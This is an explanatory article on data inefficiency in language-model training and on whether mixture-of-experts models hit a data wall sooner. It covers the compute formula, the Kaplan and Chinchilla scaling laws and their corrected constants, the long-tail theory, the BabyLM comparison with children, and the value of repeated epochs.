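# Data inefficiency in language model training and the possible data wall for mixture-of-experts models

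## How language models are trained, and what a data wall means

A large language model is a program that learns to write by predicting how existing text continues. Developers have improved these models mainly by making them bigger and training them on more text, both of which take more computing power. Computing power is growing fast, while the stock of human-written text grows slowly. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites projections that training will largely exhaust the higher-quality text within a few years. The "data wall" is the point at which more computing power stops bringing the usual gains because new useful text has run out. That point may be near because of "data inefficiency", the models' need for a very large amount of text.

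Many developers have moved from dense models, which use all their parameters on every piece of text, to mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of them each time. Nesov (2025) argued in *Slowdown After 2028* that, when trained to make the best use of computing power, these sparser models need several times more text per active parameter than dense ones, so natural text will run out sooner than older rules of thumb implied. The argument depends on a few quantities and on several terms that writers use in different senses.

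### Tokens, prediction and loss

Language models process text as tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words, single characters or punctuation marks. An English token averages about four characters, or three quarters of a word, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken* gives the example of "tiktoken is great!", which becomes six tokens: "t", "ik", "token", " is", " great" and "!". Tokenizers differ, so token counts from different developers are only roughly comparable.

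At each position in a text, the model uses the tokens so far to assign a probability to every token that could come next. In an example from Wollowski's lecture slides, *Transformers* (2024), the text so far is "Thanks for all the" and one possible next token is "fish". The model's error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually follows, so it is zero if that probability was 1, 0.69 if it was one half, and 2.3 if it was one tenth. The average error over many tokens is called the cross-entropy loss, or just the loss, and training the model means reducing it.

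A training algorithm then calculates how each of the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, affected the loss. It shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss, then repeats the process with the next batch of text. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the right answers.

Researchers judge a model by its loss on held-out text, which they keep out of training. A lower loss is better, but it cannot reach zero, because even the best possible predictor could not always guess the next word of a passage it had never seen.

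### Training compute

When a model processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Prediction therefore costs about 2N operations per token for a model with N parameters. Working out the corrections costs about twice as much again, another 4N. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, arrived in this way at 6N operations per training token, so that a run over D tokens takes

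C ≈ 6ND

floating-point operations, or FLOP. The count ignores a cost that rises with the length of the passage the model looks back over, which is a small share of the total when the model is large and the passage short.

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) describes Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (1.4 × 10¹²), or about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Chinchilla had the same compute budget as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. For Gopher the formula gives 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP, but the paper reports 5.76 × 10²³, so the formula can be off by ten or fifteen percent.

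Two models can thus cost about the same and divide the money very differently. Gopher had about one training token per parameter and Chinchilla had 20, and Chinchilla was clearly the better model. The compute-optimal division of a budget is the one that gives the lowest loss; for dense models Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. If r stands for the best number of tokens per parameter, then D = rN, and substituting this into the formula gives

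D ≈ √(rC/6).

At a constant r, a hundred times more compute calls for ten times more text.

### Epochs and overfitting

D is the number of tokens the model processes, including repeats. U, the number of unique tokens, counts each token of the training set once. An epoch is one pass over the whole set, so D divided by U is the average number of passes. OLMoE, an open model that Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024) describe in *OLMoE*, processed 5.13 trillion tokens from a training set of 4.06 trillion, or about 1.3 epochs. Developers were repeating text before they worried about running out of it. Most runs by Kaplan and colleagues lasted 250,000 steps of 512 passages with 1,024 tokens each, or 131 billion tokens in total. A run at those settings went over their full collection of 23 billion tokens almost six times. Developers also repeat some sources more than others. GPT-3 processed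 its Wikipedia portion 3.4 times but only part of its web crawl, as Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*.

While all the text is new, training loss is a fair estimate of the loss on held-out text, because the model predicts each token before training on it. Once text is repeated, training loss is no longer a reliable estimate, because the model can lower it by memorizing particular passages, which helps little with new ones. The result is overfitting, in which training loss keeps falling while held-out loss rises.

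Chen and colleagues overfit a model with 150 million parameters by training it for 100 epochs on only 75 million tokens, about a fortieth of the compute-optimal amount for its size. Held-out loss reached its minimum, 4.015, at epoch 16 and then rose for the rest of the run, so the last 84 percent of the compute made the model worse. The set-up was deliberately extreme. Kaplan and colleagues saw no overfitting on their full dataset, except possibly in their very largest models. How much repetition a model tolerates depends on how much unique text there is relative to its size.

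### What a mixture-of-experts layer does

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. Each layer has an attention part, which carries information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. In the standard proportions given by Kaplan and colleagues, the feed-forward networks hold two thirds of the parameters outside the vocabulary tables. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the single feed-forward network with n networks, called experts, and adds a small router. The layer processes each token as follows.

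1. The router takes the token's current representation, a list of numbers h, and computes a score for each expert.
2. A standard function, the softmax, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one.
3. The layer keeps the k experts with the highest weights. Only these run; each takes h and produces an output.
4. The layer multiplies each output by its expert's weight and adds the results.

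In symbols, y = Σ gᵢ(h) Eᵢ(h), where the sum runs over the k chosen experts, Eᵢ is an expert and gᵢ its weight. Suppose there are four experts with scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.1 and −1.0, and k is two. The weights are 0.64, 0.23, 0.10 and 0.03. The layer runs only the first two experts and returns 0.64 times the first expert's output plus 0.23 times the second's. The router learns its scoring during training, along with the experts.

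Each layer of OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, has 64 experts of width 1,024 and runs eight of them on each token. Those eight have a combined width of 8,192, the same as the feed-forward network in the dense model that Muennighoff and colleagues trained for comparison, so the two models do about the same amount of arithmetic per token. But OLMoE stores eight times as many feed-forward parameters. It has 6.9 billion parameters in total, of which 1.3 billion are active for any one token. These figures imply that one expert per layer, summed across all layers, has about 0.1 billion parameters and that the parts every token uses have about 0.5 billion (0.5 + 8 × 0.1 = 1.3 and 0.5 + 64 × 0.1 = 6.9). With 128 experts per layer and still eight active, the total would rise to 13.3 billion while the active count stayed at 1.3 billion, apart from a slightly larger router.

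Training compute for a mixture-of-experts model depends on its active parameters, so Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, estimate it as 6 × active parameters × tokens. The stored parameters still take up memory and add processing time. In the comparison by Muennighoff and colleagues, the mixture-of-experts model processed 23,600 tokens per second on each chip and the dense model 37,500, at nearly equal FLOP per token.

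Each expert also learns from only part of the text. If the router spreads tokens evenly, an expert in OLMoE processes one token in eight.

### What "sparsity" measures

Sparsity describes how small the active part of a model is, but papers measure it differently. Abnar and colleagues use the share of experts that are inactive. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, use the share of all parameters that are inactive, which is lower because attention runs for every token. Jha and colleagues define sparsity in their introduction as the ratio of total to active parameters, but in their experiments they compute it as the ratio of total to active experts. *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026) defines sparsity as the share of experts that are active, so a sparser model has a lower value. In the older literature on pruning, which removes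 connections from dense networks, sparsity means the share of weights that equal zero.

The definitions of sparsity differ enough to cause mistakes. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) lists Kimi K2 as having 384 experts that its router can choose from, eight of them active, and 1.04 trillion parameters, 32.6 billion of them active. The table gives the sparsity of Kimi K2 and OLMoE under each definition for mixture-of-experts models.

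| Definition | Source | OLMoE | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive experts / all experts | Abnar and colleagues | 87.5% | 97.9% |
| Inactive parameters / all parameters | Sarkar and colleagues | 81% | 97% |
| Total / active parameters | Jha and colleagues, introduction | 5.3 | 32 |
| Total / active experts | Jha and colleagues, experiments | 8 | 48 |
| Active / all experts | *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* | 0.125 | 0.021 |

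A ratio such as 1:32 is less ambiguous as long as it refers to the experts. It means that about one in 32 expert parameters is active for a given token. For example, *Hyperparameter Scaling Laws Across MoE Sparsity* (2026) includes a configuration in which a layer runs four of its 128 experts. By this measure, OLMoE is a 1:8 model and Kimi K2 is a 1:48 model.

### Three claims about a wall

*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) distinguishes training limited by compute from training limited by text. Extra compute allows training on new tokens until text becomes scarce, after which it allows only more passes over the same tokens. Discussions of a data wall concern this shift from compute-limited to text-limited training, and they mix claims that need different evidence.

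The simplest claim about a data wall is that developers have used up the available text. Testing this claim requires comparing the number of tokens the largest training runs need with the number that exist. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues could still treat text as unlimited because their runs processed fewer tokens than their dataset contained. Using up the text does not by itself stop progress, since developers can train on the same text more than once.

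Another claim is that the remaining text has little training value. It may be of poor quality; according to figures from Jha and colleagues, the filter behind DCLM-Baseline, a widely used web collection, keeps 2.4 percent of the raw crawl. It may also be repeated. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* cites 2023 experiments with dense models in which up to about four passes over the same text worked almost as well as new text, after which the gains faded quickly. A reader of Nesov's post suggested that even new text may add little, since 10,000 descriptions of different churches could amount to one lesson repeated 10,000 times. Another reader replied that the world contains many rare things, some of which appear only once in a hundred billion tokens, and that a model learns these well only if the collection keeps growing. Settling this requires training runs that hold everything else equal, not just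 token counts.

A third claim is that more useful text exists or could exist, but obtaining it and training on it costs more than the improvement is worth. Returns diminish even without a shortage of text. According to the fit by Kaplan and colleagues, when text is the limiting factor, each 10% reduction in loss requires about three times as much text. The point at which this stops being worthwhile depends on the prices of text and compute and on how much revenue a better model can bring in, so this kind of wall can move even if the stock of text stays the same.

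The claims also differ on where the wall is. If four passes over a collection are nearly as good as one pass over four times as much text, the limit is about 4U rather than U. The compute-optimal number of tokens grows with the square root of compute, so raising the limit from U to 4U leaves room for a sixteenfold increase in compute.

### Two meanings of "data-inefficient"

A training method is data-efficient if it reaches a low loss, or a high capability, from a fixed number of unique tokens. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models are more "sample-efficient", meaning they reach the same loss from fewer tokens than smaller ones. Language models look data-inefficient compared with people, who learn to speak and read from far less text. To measure data efficiency, researchers fix the training text and let everything else vary. The slowrun benchmark does this with 100 million tokens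 of web text and practically unlimited compute.

Nesov's heading "Data Inefficiency of MoE" refers instead to the larger number of tokens needed for compute-optimal training of a mixture-of-experts model. A model can learn more from a fixed amount of text and still need more text for compute-optimal training. Muennighoff and colleagues trained a dense model and a mixture-of-experts model on 130 billion tokens each, with 1.3 billion active parameters in both. The mixture-of-experts model learned more from the same amount of new text, reaching the dense model's final performance after about a third of the tokens. It had five times as many parameters in total, so the result may partly reflect the general advantage of larger models.

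With a fixed compute budget, sparse models train on more text because fewer active parameters mean less compute per token, as Abnar and colleagues observe. In a hypothetical example, if the best sparse model for Chinchilla's compute budget had 35 billion active parameters instead of 70 billion, it would train on 2.8 trillion tokens instead of 1.4 trillion. Tokens per active parameter would rise fourfold, from 20 to 80, but the text needed would only double. A large increase in this ratio therefore overstates how much more text a given compute budget requires.

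Developers also do not have to follow the compute-optimal recipe. A developer who is short of text can train a model with more active parameters on fewer tokens and accept a somewhat higher loss for the same compute. In practice, many do the opposite and train a small model on far more tokens than is compute-optimal, because a small model takes less compute to run afterwards. OLMoE, for example, was trained on nearly 4,000 tokens per active parameter.

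## Why the models need so much text (2020 to 2022)

In 2020 the standard advice was to spend most extra compute on a larger model and little on more text. Experiments published in 2022 showed that the amount of text should grow about as fast as the model, which greatly raised estimates of how much text large training runs need. The same experiments produced a formula for how much each additional token helps.

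### The 2020 advice

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, not counting the vocabulary tables, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. They found that loss follows a power law, so each doubling of an input cuts the loss by the same percentage. For example, doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5 percent as long as text is plentiful.

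"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) measured which model size reached the lowest loss at each level of compute, C. The best size grew as C^0.73, while the number of tokens grew only as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, the best model was therefore 5.4 times larger but needed only 1.9 times as much text. The paper concluded that "big models may be more important than big data." Because larger models learn more from each token, it seemed best to train a very large model and stop long before its loss levelled off.

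Developers took a similar approach with GPT-3 (175 billion parameters), Jurassic-1 (178 billion) and Gopher (280 billion), training each on 300 billion tokens. They trained Megatron-Turing NLG, with 530 billion parameters, on 270 billion tokens.

Kaplan and colleagues had noticed a problem with their recipe. By their equation for overfitting, text had to grow as compute to the power of 0.54, much faster than the recipe allowed. If both trends continued, the loss predicted from compute would eventually fall below the lowest loss attainable from the text. They estimated that this would happen at about 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, with a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten. They conjectured that such a model might have extracted all the reliable information in natural language. They thought this point was many orders of magnitude away, but Chinchilla used about two thirds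 of that compute two years later. Their estimate assumed that text would grow slowly with compute, and Chinchilla's developers overturned that part of the recipe.

### The Chinchilla experiments

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. In each run, they lowered the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the parameters, on a schedule matched to the run's length. A model reaches its best loss only after the learning rate has come down. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule of about 130 billion tokens for every model, so their measurements from earlier in a run understated what a shorter run could achieve. Hoffmann and colleagues then estimated the best split of compute in three ways.

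- They trained each model size for four different lengths and recorded which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute.
- They fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and varied the model size within each. Loss was high for models that were too small and for models so large that the budget paid for too few tokens, with a minimum in between.
- They fitted a formula for the loss to all the runs.

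| Estimate | Growth of parameters | Growth of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | C^0.73 | C^0.27 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, lowest loss along training curves | C^0.50 | C^0.50 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, fixed compute budgets | C^0.49 | C^0.51 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, fitted formula | C^0.46 | C^0.54 |

The fixed-budget method gave similar exponents on two other datasets. On web text, the exponents were 0.50 for both parameters and tokens. On computer code, they were 0.53 for parameters and 0.47 for tokens.

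Hoffmann and colleagues also tested Kaplan's recommendation against their own by training two models with 10²¹ FLOP each. One had 4.74 billion parameters, close to the optimal size under Kaplan's fit, and the other had 2.80 billion, close to the size they recommended themselves. By the 6ND formula, this budget is enough to train the larger model on about 35 billion tokens and the smaller on about 60 billion. The smaller model had the lower final loss.

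Chinchilla was the test at full scale. On MMLU, exam questions in 57 academic subjects, it answered 67.6 percent correctly, against 60.0 percent for Gopher. On 62 BIG-bench tasks it averaged 65.1 percent against Gopher's 54.4 percent, and did worse on only four. The comparison is imperfect because Chinchilla also had a better training algorithm, a slightly different tokenizer and a slightly different mix of text. Its larger training set may also have contained more of the test material, so Hoffmann and colleagues gave less weight to its scores on predicting text. Chinchilla and Gopher were their only two comparable runs at that scale, and the evidence for the exact ratio comes mostly from the smaller models.

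By the first method, a model with 1 billion parameters should train on 20.2 billion tokens, one with 10 billion on 205 billion, and one with 175 billion on 3.7 trillion. The rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter comes from these projections. GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, had trained on about a twelfth of the tokens projected for its size.

Later work traced most of the disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to their small models. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) recreated their set-up and obtained an exponent for model size close to 0.88, their figure before an adjustment for batch size. Counting the computation in the model's last layer lowered the exponent to 0.70, and correcting the warm-up, the opening phase in which the learning rate rises, lowered it to 0.60. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) instead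 simulated results from the Chinchilla formula. For models as small as Kaplan's, and with the vocabulary tables left out of the parameter count, the exponent was close to 0.73. The two sets of experiments are therefore largely consistent, but the trend measured on very small models did not hold for large ones.

### The formula and its corrected constants

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted is

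L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text, because language is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the loss added by having too few parameters, and B/D^β is the loss added by having too little text. As Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, the formula assumes that every token is new, so it does not cover repeated text.

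The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original runs from the positions and colours of points in a graph in the original paper. The published formula fitted these runs poorly, for two reasons. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 made the data term about 13 percent too large at 100 billion tokens. The fitting program had also stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them, as the original team confirmed. The early stop also explained the published margins of error, which were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs.

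| | E | A | B | α | β | Best tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original fit, before rounding | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 410.7 | 0.3392 | 0.2849 | about 70 |
| Corrected fit | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 2085.43 | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | about 20 |

The correction brought all three methods into agreement. The original constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, while the other two methods gave 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes this work as a reproduction of the Chinchilla result, but Besiroglu and colleagues reanalysed the old runs and trained no new models. They cite two other teams that found parameters and tokens should grow at roughly the same rate. One of these teams also found that the best ratio is lower when the text is of higher quality. The figure of 20 therefore depends on the training text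 and the set-up, and developers have used other ratios. For example, Epoch AI, a research institute, lists Llama 3.1 405B at 38.5 tokens per parameter.

The corrected formula shows why Chinchilla did better than Gopher with the same compute. The terms for model size and data are 0.081 and 0.075 for Chinchilla, and 0.050 and 0.132 for Gopher. Compared with Chinchilla, Gopher's extra parameters lowered its predicted loss by 0.031, but training on less text raised it by 0.057.

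### How the need for text grows with compute

At a fixed ratio r of tokens to parameters, the number of training tokens D grows with the square root of compute C: D = √(rC/6). With r = 20 and Gopher's reported budget of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, D is 1.4 trillion tokens. A budget 100 times larger needs 14 trillion, and one 10,000 times larger needs 139 trillion. If the exponent Kaplan and colleagues reported in 2020 had been right, the same 10,000-fold increase would have needed only 12 times more text, and a shortage of text would be a much more distant problem.

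The text needed for a given amount of compute grows with the square root of the best ratio of text to model size, so a ratio of 40 instead of 20 would raise it by only 41 percent. Errors in the exponent also have little effect over moderate ranges. For 100 times more compute, the corrected fit implies 9.4 times more text instead of 10 times more. However, Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that the best model size grew a little more slowly at their highest compute budgets. If that trend continues, very large runs would need smaller models and more text than the simple rule implies.

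### How much additional text helps

To halve the data term, a developer must multiply the amount of text by 2^(1/β). With the corrected β of 0.3658, that factor is about 6.7, and reducing the data term to a tenth takes about 540 times as much text. With the original β of 0.2849, each halving would take 11.4 times as much text.

The formula also gives a lower limit on the loss that a model of any size can reach with a fixed amount of text. As N grows without bound, the size term approaches zero and the loss approaches E + B/D^β. The table shows this limit for several amounts of text, using the corrected constants.

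| Training tokens, all new | Data term | Loss floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 trillion | 0.075 | 1.892 |
| 15 trillion | 0.032 | 1.849 |
| 300 trillion | 0.011 | 1.828 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.817 |

Going from 15 trillion to 300 trillion tokens removes two thirds of the remaining data term but lowers the floor by only 0.021. A difference of that size can still matter. The same formula puts the gap in loss between Gopher and Chinchilla at 0.026, and Chinchilla scored 7.6 percentage points higher on MMLU. An equal drop in loss may matter more or less in a stronger model.

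These floors are extrapolations, because the runs behind the formula ended at 500 billion tokens and 300 trillion is 600 times as many. With the original constants, the same step from 15 trillion to 300 trillion tokens would lower the floor by 0.042, twice as much. The formula's shape is also uncertain. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula that combines features of the Kaplan and Chinchilla laws. On one large set of runs, it cut the error in extrapolating to more data from 1.98 to 0.88. In the farthest extrapolations, however, it was only slightly better than the Chinchilla formula, with an error of 2.32 against 2.46.

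### The long tail of language

Models may improve slowly with more text because much of what they can learn from it appears only rarely. A few thousand common words and the main rules of grammar appear constantly, so a model learns them early. Much of the rest is particular people, places, procedures and phrases, each of which matters for very few predictions. Most of a new batch of text covers things the model already predicts well.

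Michaud, Liu and colleagues turned this idea into a theory in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023). They assumed that knowledge comes in separate pieces, called quanta, which a model either has or lacks. A quantum might be a fact, a simple skill or a small algorithm.

1. Rank the quanta from the most to the least often used, and suppose that the k-th is needed in a share of predictions proportional to k^−(s+1), where s is a positive constant.
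2. A model that has learned the first n quanta still makes errors wherever it needs one of the others. Adding up their shares gives an excess loss proportional to n^−s.
3. Suppose that learning a quantum takes a fixed number of examples. In D tokens, the number of examples of the n-th quantum is proportional to D × n^−(s+1), so the number of quanta learned grows as D^(1/(s+1)).
4. Combining the last two steps gives an excess loss proportional to D^−(s/(s+1)), which has the same form as the data term in the Chinchilla formula.

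The corrected β of 0.366 corresponds to an s of about 0.58. At that value, a quantum ten times further down the list is 38 times rarer, and learning twice as many quanta takes about three times as much text. Each new quantum helps with fewer predictions than the ones before it.

Michaud and colleagues tested the mechanism on an artificial problem made of 500 small tasks whose frequencies followed a power law. The networks learned the tasks roughly in order of frequency and each one quite suddenly, while the average loss fell smoothly. In real language models, some tokens became predictable at one model size, but predictions of most tokens improved gradually over several sizes, so a typical prediction probably draws on many pieces of knowledge. The theory also predicts that the exponent for parameters equals s, which is 0.58 here. The corrected Chinchilla fit gives 0.35, so at least one of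 the theory's simplifying assumptions does not hold there.

Other explanations also start from the statistics of language. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts the data exponent from how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with distance and how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls as more of the preceding text becomes available. The formula has no adjustable constants, and it closely matched the results of training small models on simple stories and on Wikipedia text. This explanation emphasizes faint long-range patterns instead of rare facts. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) studies a much simpler model that predicts each token from the previous one alone. The paper derives a power law for model size from the fact that a few words are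 very common and most are rare. Rare items may therefore help explain the size term as well as the data term.

If the long-tail explanation is right, the slow rate of improvement applies to text drawn at random from a fixed mixture. Text chosen to cover material that is rare in the training data should improve the model more per token, but such text may be scarce and hard to find.

### The comparison with people

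Children learn language from far fewer words than language models do. The BabyLM challenge, a research competition that began in 2023, asks participants to train the best model they can on about as many words as a child hears. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, including overheard speech, or 24 to 84 million by the age of 12. The organisers rounded this up to 100 million. They put the gap between children and modern language models at three to four orders of magnitude, and it has since widened. At three quarters of a word per token, Chinchilla was trained on about 10,000 times BabyLM's 100 million words, and Llama 3 8B, with 15 trillion tokens, on about 110,000 times.

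More than half of the competition's text is transcribed or scripted speech, and about 40 percent comes from sources intended or suitable for children. In the first round, repeated passes over the text did not count towards the word limit. The best entries used an architecture called LTG-BERT and beat Llama 2, a model trained on trillions of words, in the competition's evaluation. This suggests that models can learn grammar from much less text than large models receive. It does not show that 100 million words can replace trillions in general, because the tests covered grammar and language understanding, and entrants could train their models further for some of the tasks. Many teams tried presenting the text in order of difficulty, with little success.

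*Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that entries trained with more compute tended to score higher, even though all of them had a limited amount of text. Some of the gains in data efficiency therefore required more computation. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes the next round, which again included tasks with text alone and with text and images. The fourth round adds a multilingual track, and its workshop takes place in Budapest at the end of October 2026.

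One objection to the comparison is that children learn from more than words. They also see, hear and touch the things people talk about, ask questions, and notice how others respond. If the senses account for much of the gap, models given pictures along with text should need fewer words. The evidence from BabyLM is discouraging so far. The organisers of the second round concluded that making good use of images remained a major challenge for current architectures. However, still images paired with text are a poor substitute for a child's experience, so this result does not rule out a large role for the senses. Video is also harder than text to learn from by prediction, because a model can assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary but has no comparable list of possible next frames.

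Another objection is that evolution has already shaped a child's brain, while a language model usually starts from random parameters. Warstadt and colleagues list innate biases about the structure of language among the possible reasons why people learn so efficiently. On this view, a fair comparison would count evolution as part of the training, and developers could try to improve models by building useful biases into their architecture. The success of LTG-BERT shows that architecture matters when there is little text, although its designers made general improvements to the transformer and did not copy any human bias.

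Models also learn far more facts than any person. Hoffmann and colleagues list average MMLU scores of 34.5 percent for ordinary human raters, 67.6 percent for Chinchilla and an estimated 89.8 percent for experts. Nobody learns law, astronomy, clinical medicine and the contents of millions of web pages from 100 million words. According to the long-tail explanation, models need much of their text because of this breadth, since each additional rare subject requires its own text. But breadth does not explain why a model needs many examples of a fact that a person can remember after one reading.

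## What a repeated token is worth (2023 to 2026)

Before 2023, developers of large language models usually trained on most of their text only once and tried to remove duplicates beforehand. Once compute-optimal training required trillions of tokens, they needed to know how much a second or a tenth pass over the same text was worth. Experiments since then have generally found that a second pass is nearly as good as new text and that a third and fourth still help a good deal. Results differ on how fast the value falls after that, and on whether spare compute should go into more passes or a larger model.

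### Repetition as a fault

Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, trained models on 100 billion tokens each. In their main experiment, 90 percent of the tokens were new and 10 percent came from a small subset repeated many times. The repeated share stayed at 10 percent, so they repeated smaller subsets more times.

Repetition hurt a model with 800 million parameters most when 0.1 percent of the data appeared about 100 times, making up about a tenth of what the model trained on. The model then did only about as well as one with 340 million parameters. Leaving out the repeated data would have done much less harm.

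Repeating data a few times did little damage, and neither did repeating a tiny subset very many times. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the damage peaks in between because the model's capacity is limited. By their rough figures, a model with 800 million parameters has a loss of 2.0, one with 400 million has a loss of 2.2, and memorized text has a loss of zero. If the repeated text is a tenth of the training data and memorizing it takes up half of the larger model, the average training loss is 0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98, slightly below 2.0. Memorization therefore lowers the training loss even though predictions on new text get worse. With only a few repeats, the model cannot memorize the subset, and when the subset is tiny, memorizing it takes little capacity.

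Repeated training data harmed some abilities more than loss on ordinary text showed. Hernandez and colleagues tested copying with the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, repeated 11 times. When repeats made up 3 percent of the training tokens, copying worsened as much as if the model had been a third of its size, while loss on ordinary text worsened no more than if the model had been 15 percent smaller.

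In a newer experiment with a similar design, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues repeated 10 percent of the training tokens up to 20,000 times. They again found the worst damage at an intermediate number of repeats (*Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, 2026, cited in Chai and Xiong, *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, 2026).

Hernandez and colleagues extrapolated their results to models with hundreds of billions of parameters and predicted that repeating data only twice would cause significant damage. They expected the effect to be weaker in practice because real training runs are longer than 100 billion tokens.

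### Four epochs at almost no cost

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, published a year before the OLMoE paper, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) repeated the whole training set instead of a small part of it. They trained more than 400 dense models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, on up to 900 billion tokens and for up to 1,500 epochs. They used text from C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, and reshuffled it after every epoch.

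One set of runs fixed the compute and varied the number of unique tokens. A model with 8.7 billion parameters processed 178 billion tokens, either in one pass over new text or in four passes over 44 billion tokens. The final loss was only 0.5 percent higher with four passes. Models with 4.2 billion parameters showed no significant difference on 19 language tasks up to about four passes, after which scores began to drop. In runs with 44 passes, the loss started rising midway through training.

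In another set of runs, they fixed the text at 100 million, 400 million or 1.5 billion tokens and increased the compute. For a single pass over 100 million tokens, the compute-optimal model has about 7 million parameters. Training with 20 to 60 times as many parameters and epochs gave the lowest loss, less than half that of the single-pass model, but took about 7,000 times as much compute. A model can therefore learn much more from a text than it does in a single pass, but only with far more compute.

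Muennighoff and colleagues summarized the results by converting repeated tokens into an equivalent number of new ones:

D' = U + U R* (1 − exp(−R/R*)).

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of epochs after the first, and R* is a constant that they fitted to their runs at about 15. D' replaces D in the Chinchilla formula. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025), which applies the same framework to diffusion models, explains D' as an approximation to a sum in which each pass is worth a fixed percentage less than the one before. That percentage is between 6% and 7% when R* is 15.

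| Epochs | Tokens processed | Equivalent new tokens (D') | Value of the last pass, compared with new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | U | U | 100% |
| 4 | 4U | 3.7U | 85% |
| 16 | 16U | 10.5U | 38% |
| 40 | 40U | 14.9U | 8% |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 16U | 0% |

Suppose a developer has 15 trillion unique tokens. Four passes over them would count as 56 trillion new tokens and, with the corrected Chinchilla constants, would lower the data term of the loss from 0.032 to 0.020. Endless repetition would count as 240 trillion and lower it to 0.011. The first three repeats would therefore provide about 60 percent of the reduction possible through repetition. This calculation applies the formula to more than 300 times as much text as the four-epoch run, which used 44 billion tokens.

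The formula cannot describe a loss that rises, and Muennighoff and colleagues acknowledged that it greatly underestimated the loss in runs where this happened. It also discounts parameters beyond the compute-optimal number for the unique text. In their fit, excess parameters lost value faster than repeated tokens, so they advised using most additional compute for more epochs. When they tested this with 25 billion unique tokens and 9.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, a model with 27 percent fewer parameters than under the Chinchilla split, trained for more epochs, reached a lower loss.

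They also found that Python code could replace up to half of the text without lowering average scores on the language tasks. Doubling the data by adding code and then training for four epochs would therefore give eight times as many useful training tokens as one pass over the text alone.

### Adding a cost for overfitting

Lovelace and colleagues describe repetition differently. In their formula, a repeated token helps as much as a new one but also adds to a separate cost of overfitting. They trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens of FineWeb, a filtered web collection, for up to 16 epochs. First they fitted the Chinchilla formula to the single-epoch runs, then they measured how much worse the longer runs were than it predicted. The simplest version of their law is

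L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P R N/U.

The last term is the penalty for overfitting. It grows with the number of extra passes and with the size of the model relative to the unique text. P depends on the training method. A version with an exponent on each factor fits better. In that version, doubling the number of extra passes multiplies the penalty by about 3.2.

Repeating data can still lower the loss despite overfitting. For a model with 250 million parameters trained for eight epochs on 200 million tokens, Lovelace and colleagues estimate that overfitting adds 0.135 to the loss. Their constants imply that training on 1.6 billion tokens of new text instead would have lowered the loss by 0.83 compared with a single epoch, so repetition achieved most of that reduction.

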